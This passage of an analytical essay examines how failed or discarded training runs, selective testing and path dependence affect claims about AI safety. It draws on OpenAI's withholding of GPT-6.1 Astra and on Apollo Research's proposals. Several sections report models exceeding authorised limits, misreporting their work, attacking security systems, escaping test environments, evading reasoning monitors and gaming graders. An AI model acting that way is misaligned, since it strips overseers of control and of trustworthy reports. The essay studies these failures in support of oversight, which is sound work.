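|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluations | Intermediate checkpoints, including their written reasoning | A tendency that appeared during training and later disappeared from view |
| Data inspections | Fine-tuning data, training tasks, reward models and the model's recorded attempts | Whether training itself rewarded the tendency |
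| Process reviews | The developer's record of what it saw and how it responded | Repeated corrections that may have hidden a problem |

Apollo Research argues that developers study their own runs mainly to fix problems with capability and usability, and have little commercial reason to look for flaws that users will not notice. Outsiders cannot check a developer's assurances without access to confidential material, but an independent assessor could review that material and publish only the conclusion. The main obstacle is that training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and some can be stated in a single sentence, which an assessor could not forget. Apollo Research therefore suggests starting with old runs, or with the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. It expects no delay to releases, because the work can proceed alongside training.

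All of this concerns the run that took place. Apollo Research's example of a conclusion worth certifying is that no intermediate checkpoint was gaming its training in pursuit of a badly misaligned goal. Apollo does not claim that such a finding would hold for a run with another seed, and does not ask developers to repeat runs.

The discussion of causes comes closest to a claim about other runs. A tendency might come from one faulty dataset or from a weak pressure spread across hundreds of training tasks, and Apollo Research thinks the faulty dataset would be easier to fix and to avoid in future. Both causes belong to the recipe, so either would give some reason to expect the same tendency in a replicate. Removing a single faulty dataset could eliminate the tendency, but if the pressure is spread across many tasks, a small change to the recipe would probably leave it in place. Inspecting the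 data can suggest which explanation is right, but to test it, the developer would need twin runs with and without the suspect data.

Process reviews would show outsiders which branches a developer abandoned, along with any repairs it made to the grader and any examples of better conduct it added. Each of these responses may be reasonable, but Apollo Research warns that together they amount to a second round of optimisation, which can select for models that no longer show the warning signs. If a developer had trained o3 this way until its reasoning stopped mentioning graders, the final checkpoint could have shown no warning signs while its honesty still depended on what it thought the grader would reward.

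## GPT-6.1 Astra and the runs the public does not see

Outsiders rarely learn about training that a developer has abandoned. One exception came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 28 September and that OpenAI confirmed it later that day. The Journal had spoken to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, so most of what the public knows about the tests comes from the company.

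OpenAI's testers had found that the model exceeded its instructions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that it was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. However, it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within authorised limits.

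Some news reports described the model as scrapped or shelved, while Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) described it as delayed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The decision did not affect GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work, which OpenAI released.

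OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for future versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the faults (Jackson, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, 2026). A base model is the product of pretraining, before the later stages that shape how it behaves. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

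### An altered version, not a replicate

OpenAI set out to change the training for GPT-6.2 Astra, so it is not a replicate of GPT-6.1 Astra. If the company kept to its plan, the two models share a base model but had different later training stages. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 passed OpenAI's review and GPT-6.1 failed, but this does not make the failure rate one in three, because the three versions had different training recipes and any that share a base model are not independent.

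The sequence does give some evidence about slightly altered recipes. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a harder test, in which the models had a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Much of the training behind these results probably carried over to GPT-6.1 Astra, yet within four weeks of GPT-6 Astra's release OpenAI had withheld the newer model for exceeding its authorisation.

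Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the decline came from a change to the recipe or from chance. The trade-off Jain described suggests that the recipe was responsible. If training rewarded the model for pushing through obstacles, and some of those obstacles were limits set by the user, most seeds would probably have shown the same fault. A few replicates of GPT-6.1 would test this, and twin runs with and without the extra persistence training would test it more directly. OpenAI said it would investigate the cause, but one bad run is not enough to distinguish a flawed recipe from chance.

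It is also hard to say how far GPT-6.2 corrected the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. According to the card, GPT-6.2 performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. The card compares GPT-6.2 with the last released version, so it does not show whether GPT-6.2 is much better than the withheld model or only slightly better.

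### Five attempts and one announcement

OpenAI's decision became public, but a developer could discard a run without telling anyone. To see what this does to the evidence, suppose that a laboratory trains one recipe up to five times with independent seeds. It stops at the first run that passes its safety test and announces only that run. Assume for now that the test is perfect. The laboratory will have something to announce unless all five runs fail, so for a recipe with failure rate p the chance of an announcement is

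1 − p⁵.

A recipe that fails 60% of the time yields an announcement with probability 1 − 0.078, or 92%, compared with 99.999% for one that fails 10% of the time. An outsider who hears of a clean run has learned very little about which recipe the laboratory used, because the evidence favours the better recipe by only 1.08 to 1, the ratio of the two probabilities. If the laboratory had had to report its first run whatever the result, a clean run would have favoured the better recipe by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25 to 1.

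This is survivorship bias, which means judging a whole group by the members that passed a selection. An outsider who considers the two recipes equally likely starts with an expected failure rate of 35%. A clean first run that the laboratory had to report lowers this to 25%, but a clean run picked from up to five attempts lowers it only to 34%.

The laboratory could restore the missing information by publishing one more number, the count of its attempts.

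| What the laboratory reports | Probability if the recipe fails 10% of the time | Probability if it fails 60% of the time | Which recipe the report favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean run, number of attempts unknown | 99.999% | 92% | The better one, 1.08 to 1 |
| A clean run on the first attempt | 90% | 40% | The better one, 2.25 to 1 |
| A clean run on the second attempt | 9% | 24% | The worse one, 2.7 to 1 |
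| A clean run on the third attempt | 0.9% | 14% | The worse one, 16 to 1 |
| A clean run on the fifth attempt | 0.009% | 5.2% | The worse one, 576 to 1 |

If the laboratory reports how many runs it made, the same clean model can be evidence for either recipe, depending on the number. Even the laboratory's computing bill would help distinguish them, since the worse recipe needs 2.3 runs on average and the better one 1.1. Without this information, another laboratory that copies the published method and can afford only one run may face a 60% chance of failure with no warning.

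The calculation uses only two possible recipes, with widely different failure rates. But allowing more retries weakens the evidence further, whatever the rates. With ten attempts allowed, even the recipe that fails 60% of the time leads to an announcement 99.4% of the time.

### What the safety test is for

A developer can reply that discarding bad runs is what a safety test is for. The reply is correct about the released model. If the test is perfect, that model is good whether it came from the first attempt or the fifth, and its users have no reason to care about the discarded runs.

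The reply survives an imperfect test too, as long as the recipe and the test stay the same. As before, if the test catches a share s of bad runs and raises no false alarms, a run is bad and passes with probability a = p(1 − s), and it passes for any reason with probability b = a + 1 − p. The laboratory reaches attempt k only if the previous k − 1 runs all failed the test, which has probability (1 − b)^(k−1). Given that attempt k is the first to pass, the chance that its model is bad is

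(1 − b)^(k−1) × a / [(1 − b)^(k−1) × b] = a/b.

The number of attempts cancels out, leaving the earlier formula for a single run. For a recipe that fails 60% of the time and a test that catches 80% of bad runs, a is 0.12 and b is 0.52, so the released model is bad with probability 23%. For the recipe that fails 10% of the time, the probability is 2.2%.

Retrying makes the laboratory more likely to release something. With the worse recipe and a single attempt, a bad model reaches the public only 12% of the time, because 48% of the time the laboratory has nothing to release. With up to five attempts, the laboratory has nothing to release only 2.5% of the time, and a bad model reaches the public 22% of the time. This increase happens because the laboratory tests more bad models, even though the test is as good as before.

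The number of attempts also matters to an outsider who does not know which recipe the laboratory used. If the outsider starts from even odds, the chance that the released model is bad is 9.7% if it passed on the first attempt, 12.5% if the outsider knows only that the laboratory allowed itself up to five attempts, and 22% if the laboratory discloses that the model came from the third attempt. Two earlier failures suggest that the recipe often fails, and with such a recipe, a larger share of the models that pass are bad ones the test missed. So the reply fully answers the claim about the model only if the test is perfect or the recipe's failure rate is already known.

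Developers make a claim about their training recipe when they credit good results to a method. *Path to Astra*, for example, attributes GPT-6 Astra's better alignment to long-running work on pretraining and on grading during reinforcement learning. This may well be right, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol supports it. But how strongly one successful model supports the methods behind it depends on how many similar attempts came before and how they turned out.

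### Changing the recipe between attempts

The arithmetic assumes that the laboratory changes only the seed. But a developer that finds a fault will usually try to fix it, as OpenAI did. If the fix works, the failure rate falls and the next model is more likely to be good, which is the best argument for changing a recipe instead of repeating it.

Apollo Research cautions that the fix can also hide the warning signs. Suppose changes to the training halve the failure rate from 60% to 30%, but the test then catches only 40% of bad models instead of 80%. A model that passes now has a 20% chance of being bad (0.18/0.88), compared with 23% before. Nearly all of the improvement is lost, although the developer would see the pass rate rise from 52% to 88%.

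Tests of the Astra models seem to be becoming less reliable. According to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more awareness of being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had reported in September that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. These changes may have come with greater capability, and there is no evidence that repairs to GPT-6.1 caused them. But they make it harder to tell whether a later version passed because the fault was gone or because it was better hidden.

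Whether a model passes also depends on who designs the test. On the day that OpenAI confirmed its decision about GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. Jackson writes that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, though it often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra had respected security limits better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be true because the scenarios were different, but a developer using them to decide which run to keep would have got different answers.

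### Keeping the best score

Stopping at the first pass is a fairly harmless way to select a model. A laboratory that tries several models and publishes the highest score also makes that score misleading.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test many unreleased variants privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

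If 27 variants were equally good and their ratings differed only by luck, the best rating would be about two standard deviations above the true value on average. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model and received different ratings, so luck does affect the results. Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead would usually be genuine. Collecting new votes on the winner alone would show how much of the lead is genuine.

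A safety team would have the same problem if it trained five models and released the one with the lowest measured rate of deception. The chosen model would probably be better than a random one of the five, but its true rate of deception would tend to be higher than the measured one. As with the leaderboard, the remedy is to test the chosen model again on questions that were not used to choose it.

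Retesting one model until it passes is much worse than retraining. Suppose a test catches a bad model 80% of the time, independently on each try. If the developer allows five tries and counts a single pass as success, a bad model gets through with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. For the recipe that fails 60% of the time, half the models released this way would be bad. Outsiders can't distinguish a model that passed on its fifth test from a fifth model that passed on its first unless the developer tells them.

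### Logbooks and announcements

In 2022, Zhang, Roller and colleagues at Meta published the logbook of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, alongside their paper *OPT*. The logbook is one of the fullest records of a large training run. The engineers noted failures, restarts and changes of settings as they happened. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. When the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate.

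Restarting after a hardware failure does not favour good outcomes, because the failure has nothing to do with how the model was turning out. Restarting after a divergence does, because the engineers abandoned a path on account of its results. The lower learning rates also mean that the finished model came from a recipe nobody had written down at the start, so anyone who wanted to replicate the run would need the logbook.

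Google's account of the PaLM restarts was much shorter, while *K2-Horizon* also counted the spikes on abandoned branches. These records cover loss stability, an engineering matter that developers discuss fairly openly. A comparable record for safety would list each candidate a developer trained, the recipe and checkpoint it started from, the tests it failed, and what the developer changed before trying again.

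OpenAI's statements in 2026 contain parts of such a record. *Path to Astra* discloses that the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment and breached another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI held back larger reinforcement-learning runs for future Astra versions for longer, and on 28 August it restarted one large run that it had paused. "Restarted" could mean that the run continued from its last checkpoint or that it began again. OpenAI gave the security of the training environment as its reason for the pause, so the pause resembles a stop for a hardware failure more than a judgment about the model.

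Another interruption did follow from a model's behaviour. On 20 September, an agent in training that OpenAI had designed to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run was stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 25 September and said that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone compiling a record of failed runs would want to include this one and to know whether OpenAI later resumed, repaired or discarded it.

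A count based on announcements will tend to miss early failures. GPT-6.1 Astra's absence was newsworthy because the model had a name, a planned launch date and waiting customers. But OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before release. A candidate that fails the earlier review may never have a public name. If a developer is stricter at that stage, outsiders will hear about fewer of its failures, and its recipes will seem more reliable.

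Developers also have commercial reasons to say little. Jackson notes that some users responded to the news about GPT-6.1 by promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and argues that a private company should not decide whether such a model is safe to release. A company that admits to two failed attempts will look worse than a rival that had four and mentioned none. Requiring every developer to report its attempts would remove this disadvantage. If the details would reveal training secrets, the report could go to an independent assessor, such as the process reviewers that Apollo Research proposes. The assessor would still have to decide what counts as an attempt, since a developer could describe a failed run as an experiment, or call every small change to the settings a new recipe and report no failures for each.

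## Which claims monitoring can support and which need repeated runs

What a developer wants to claim determines whether it has to disclose its failed attempts or make further runs. The table lists eight common claims about training, roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| This model behaves acceptably on tested inputs | Tests of this model | HANS exposed the shared-words shortcut in any single BERT copy |
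| A change at a given step caused an effect in this run | A twin from the same checkpoint without the change | One new row of text at step 200 of a GPT-2 run |
| Data of a certain kind have a given average effect | One run with many treated and untreated items that barely affect each other | Benchmark questions that appeared at different rates in one OLMo run |
| Ordinary test accuracy will vary by a given amount | The error rate of one run, and repeated runs of similar recipes to show that the formula applies | The formula fitted 60,000 image classifiers but not three models that reasoned in Greek |
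| The recipe reliably avoids a trait | Replicates of the whole recipe, and a monitor with a known detection rate | Protection that held in every seed was much weaker after a repeat of the document stage |
| One method is safer than another | Several full runs of each method, with each run as one data point | Reward-hacking safeguards with three seeds each |
| A small alteration would leave the result intact | Runs with the alteration, from more than one seed | OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra within four weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra |
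| The failure rate is below 1% | 299 clean runs with a perfect monitor, or strong evidence from similar recipes | No large model comes close: ten good runs at 7 billion weights still allow 26% |

One run is enough for the claim about tested inputs. To show the effect of a change or of a kind of data, a developer also needs a comparison, but a branch or a set of held-back documents can provide one. The prediction about test accuracy needs one run of the recipe and an assumption based on other recipes. The last four claims are about runs the developer has not made.

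Comparisons between methods are easy to overrate, because a large test set gives each model a small error bar that leaves out the variation between seeds. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes such a mistake. With one seed, a model's error score fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the amount of fine-tuning data grew, and one step, from 2,000 to 2,348 examples, was statistically significant. The researchers then repeated the training with three new seeds at each of the four data sizes. The average score at each size was between 0.0397 and 0.0407, with no sign that more data helped.

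Mistaking a useless change for an improvement may be common when each change is tested with only one seed. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) cites an estimate that such a test would count about one useless change in seven as an improvement. The estimate comes from 693 runs of unchanged code on a small training benchmark. If the same rate applied to safety methods, a laboratory that tested seven useless safeguards once each could expect to adopt about one of them.

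### High and low path dependence

Claims about other runs would be much easier to support if training nearly always led to the same kind of model. Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, describe what training would look like if it did and if it did not. They define path dependence as how much a model's behaviour depends on the details of training, including chance and small changes to the recipe.

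Several mechanisms could make path dependence high. A network might have a few distinct and stable ways of organising what it knows, so that a run that enters one stays there. A feature the network learns early may lower the loss so far that little pressure remains to learn an alternative. Some solutions consist of many steps that are useless on their own, and training may find these solutions only along certain routes.

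Other mechanisms would make it low. A network may abruptly replace its early machinery late in training, as in grokking, when a network that had memorised its examples suddenly learns the general rule. A task may have only one really good solution, which every run eventually reaches. There may also be so many low-loss paths between apparently different solutions that a run rarely gets stuck in one.

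The BERT models fell into clusters and mostly stayed in them, while 48 of the 50 Pythia runs went through the same states in the same order. The BERT results also weaken the argument from low-loss paths, because two solutions connected by such a path are not necessarily equivalent.

A check halfway through a run is a good guide to the finished model when path dependence is high, but a poor guide to other runs. When path dependence is low, the finished model is a good guide to other runs, but it may have reorganised late in training, so what the halfway check found may no longer hold. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether consistency within a run trades off against consistency across runs. In the question-forming experiment, some runs had neither, since their off-distribution accuracy fluctuated throughout training and other seeds settled on different rules.

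Readers of the post disagreed about how path-dependent training is. One was willing to bet that most current architectures have almost no path dependence, because results generally replicate. Another thought nobody had conclusively shown this for any training process, since that would require showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Both comments fit the later evidence, because the results that replicate best are losses and average scores, which reveal little about behaviour on unusual inputs.

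Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, tries to explain why there are loss barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT but generally not between copies of RoBERTa and T5, which were pretrained for longer. Kirk suggests that short pretraining leaves a model with many features that would work about equally well for a new task, so chance determines which of them fine-tuning uses, while longer pretraining makes one set of features stand out, so every copy uses it.

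Developers at the time trained their largest models on each text only once and stopped when much more training would still have helped. Kirk therefore expected fine-tuning of those models to be path-dependent. Training the models for longer might make fine-tuned copies more alike, but the copies could then all generalise badly in the same way.

Kirk calls the argument speculative, and some later evidence is against it. In experiments by Kwok and colleagues, more pretraining sometimes raised the barriers between fine-tuned copies of BERT. After safety training, copies from one pretraining run refused nearly the same harmful requests, so fine-tuning can give consistent results on a measure that matters for safety. The argument only concerns copies of a single pretrained model. Even if those all turned out alike, copies from a new pretraining run could differ from them.

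### A premise that one run cannot supply

One clean run is strong evidence about the recipe if path dependence is low for the trait, but it cannot show that path dependence is low. Suppose a developer gives even odds to two possibilities. In the first, every seed gives the same result, which is as likely to be bad as good. In the second, the failure rate is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The first run has a one-half chance of being clean under either possibility, so a clean run does not change the odds between them.

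The chance that the next run fails depends heavily on those odds. If all seeds give the same result, the chance is now zero. If they vary, it is one third, as in the earlier calculation. A developer who started with even odds should estimate the chance at 17%, and one who was already 90% sure that seeds don't matter should estimate it at 3.3%. Both have seen the same run, so their estimates differ only because of what they believed beforehand.

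A second run gives evidence about the premise that all seeds give the same result. If it is also clean, the chance that they do rises from 50% to 60%, and if it is bad, the chance falls to zero. The repeated runs can also come from similar recipes, because evidence from those can justify the prior. A theory might also predict that all seeds will give the same result, but someone would have to check it against repeated runs before relying on it.

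The cases include repeated runs that support the premise of low path dependence for average test scores and the prediction of common text, but not for goals. The closest support for goals comes from the maze agents. Brown and Young could predict these agents' preferences from the recipe alone, but the agents were small networks, with only one per training sequence. The o3 study followed a single reinforcement-learning run. Other results suggest the opposite of the premise. Six-layer networks learned different rules from the same sentences, and three models with the same protective training responded differently to an unfamiliar instruction. A developer who assumes that path dependence is low for goals is relying on evidence about other traits.

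Agreement between seeds also would not show that a slightly altered recipe gives the same result. For example, a short period of training with an added penalty could move a network to a state that the original recipe would almost never reach from random starting weights. A claim about a small alteration therefore needs runs that include the alteration, however many replicates of the original recipe exist.

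### When only the deployed model matters

If users will only ever deal with one fixed model, what other seeds would have produced is largely irrelevant. The developer can keep testing that model, and no replicate could provide better evidence about how it behaves on those tests.

The recipe still matters if the tests can miss something, since an unreliable recipe leaves more bad models among those that pass. Tests are most likely to miss traits that appear only off-distribution.

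The objection also assumes that the model stays the same, but developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If a successor comes from a new run, the old model's test results don't measure the new one. Even if it comes from further training of the old model, the old results can mislead. The branches in the refusal experiment scored about the same until another stage of training separated them.

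Hebbar and Hubinger warn that under high path dependence, another laboratory copying the recipe might have to follow it very exactly to get the same alignment, particularly if alignment is more sensitive than capability to small changes, which they think likely. But if alignment and capability depend closely on each other, they add, an inexact copy would damage both, and the laboratory would notice the loss of capability. The BERT copies give little reason to count on this safeguard, because they performed almost equally well on the ordinary test but very differently on HANS.

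A claim that a safety method works applies to models other than the deployed one, so monitoring the deployed model is not enough to support it. One of the reward-hacking safeguards kept two models clean and failed on the third. A developer could reasonably use one of the clean models after testing it, but should not recommend the safeguard to others on the same evidence.

### What another frontier run would cost

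Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. It multiplied 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips by a rental price of about $2 an hour. The estimate is quite uncertain because xAI's public statements about the training were vague. A 2026 Epoch AI overview still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024, Epoch AI found that costs were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, which would have raised them about 18-fold over the same period. Growth may have slowed, or the data may lack the most expensive recent runs.

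If each run cost as much as Grok 4's, comparing two methods with five full runs each would cost $4.9 billion. The 59 clean runs needed to bound a failure rate at 5% would cost $29 billion, and the 299 needed to bound it at 1% would cost $147 billion. For comparison, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent in the first half of the year went on training, research and internal use.

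Nobody will establish a failure rate below 1% with full frontier runs, but a single replicate is more feasible. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models took about 10% of that. Repeating each of those runs once would have raised the total by about 10%. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final runs took 12% and 23%. A replicate would also occupy chips that the developer could use for its next model, which may be a greater obstacle than the price.

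### Repeating only the last stage

Developers can save most of this money by keeping the pretrained model and repeating only the training that follows. These repeats capture some of the variation between runs. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that when researchers fine-tuned BERT many times, changing only the seed, the best run was substantially better than the average run, especially on small datasets. But the repeats all start from the same pretrained model, so they can't show how results vary between pretraining seeds.

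In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small language models, varying only the seed. The training text contained statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates, so the models had to infer the map. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines that each joined a pair of cities. The four cities in a training question were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, while the off-distribution test mixed cities from the two groups.

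The pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, and the median model got 89% of the familiar kind of question right. On the mixed questions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. Picking models by their loss would not have helped find those 15, because the 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of them, about as many as a random choice of 27 would.

Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models 14 times each. Borderline models varied a good deal from one fine-tuning to the next, but good and bad models stayed that way. A developer with one of the 216 bad models could have repeated the fine-tuning 14 times, failed every time, and wrongly concluded that the recipe could not produce the skill.

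The difference was in how the models represented the cities internally. When Yang and Park trained two bad models to imitate the internal activity of a good one, their accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good model's predictions made their predictions more like its own but left their accuracy at about 7%. So two models can behave similarly before fine-tuning but learn different things from it.

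A developer can look for this difference in a single model by fine-tuning it with a penalty on changes to its internal activity. Under this penalty, models that did well on familiar questions also tended to do well on mixed ones (correlation 0.67). But Yang and Park needed the other runs to learn what a good or bad result means. Most of their evidence comes from this artificial world, though they transferred a skill between seeds of two Pythia models in the same way.

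### Smaller runs, branches and partial restarts

Smaller runs can repeat the whole recipe, including pretraining. If each used 1% of the computing of a frontier run, 59 replicates would cost $289 million, less than one more copy of Grok 4. Small runs miss any variation that appears only in large models, and the spread between seeds can change with size. Yang and Park taught Pythia models facts about invented people and then asked questions that combined two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million weights, and from 30% to 54% at 410 million. Anyone who studied only the smaller models would have underestimated the spread at the larger size, although two outlier runs may account for part of it.

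Branches from several checkpoints keep the model at full size. Three branches that start 10%, 50% and 90% of the way through a run cost as much as 1.5 full runs, or $735 million at Grok 4's price. They can show when an outcome stops being sensitive to later events. They miss the variation that arises before the earliest branch, which could be most of it, and adding later checkpoints from the same run doesn't capture it.

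Partial reinitialisation means replacing some of a trained model's weights with random ones and training it again, as Zhao and colleagues did with the last layers of Qwen2.5. It doesn't capture variation in what the other layers have learned. The last layers may be a good choice, because Yang and Park could transfer the skill between Pythia models only through deep layers. However, new deep layers on top of the same early ones may learn the same thing again.

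A related shortcut is to vary only the starting weights or only the order of the data, which gives nearly the full spread in the loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training five models with 300 million weights in each of three ways. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both sources of chance varied, 0.0076 with only the starting weights and 0.0072 with only the data order. But each run starts from scratch, so the shortcut saves no computing. It also leaves out any effect of the source that stays fixed. In Yang and Park's models, good generalisation depended on the combination of starting weights and data order. A run's score did not predict how its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how its data order would do with other starting weights.

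Bad results from these substitutes are more informative than clean ones. If repeating the last stage or branching from a checkpoint produces a model with the unwanted trait, the recipe evidently does not always prevent it. The developer still knows nothing about the variation the method left out, even if every repeat is clean. A bad result in a smaller run is weaker evidence, because the fault may disappear in larger models.

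Developers can also reserve full replicates for the claims that matter most. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports one run of most configurations, with added seeds only for the one on which its conclusions depended most. A developer could likewise replicate the recipe whose safety it intends to cite. With a perfect monitor, a single replicate has a 50% chance of exposing a recipe that fails in half of its runs, but only a 1% chance if the recipe fails in one run in a hundred.
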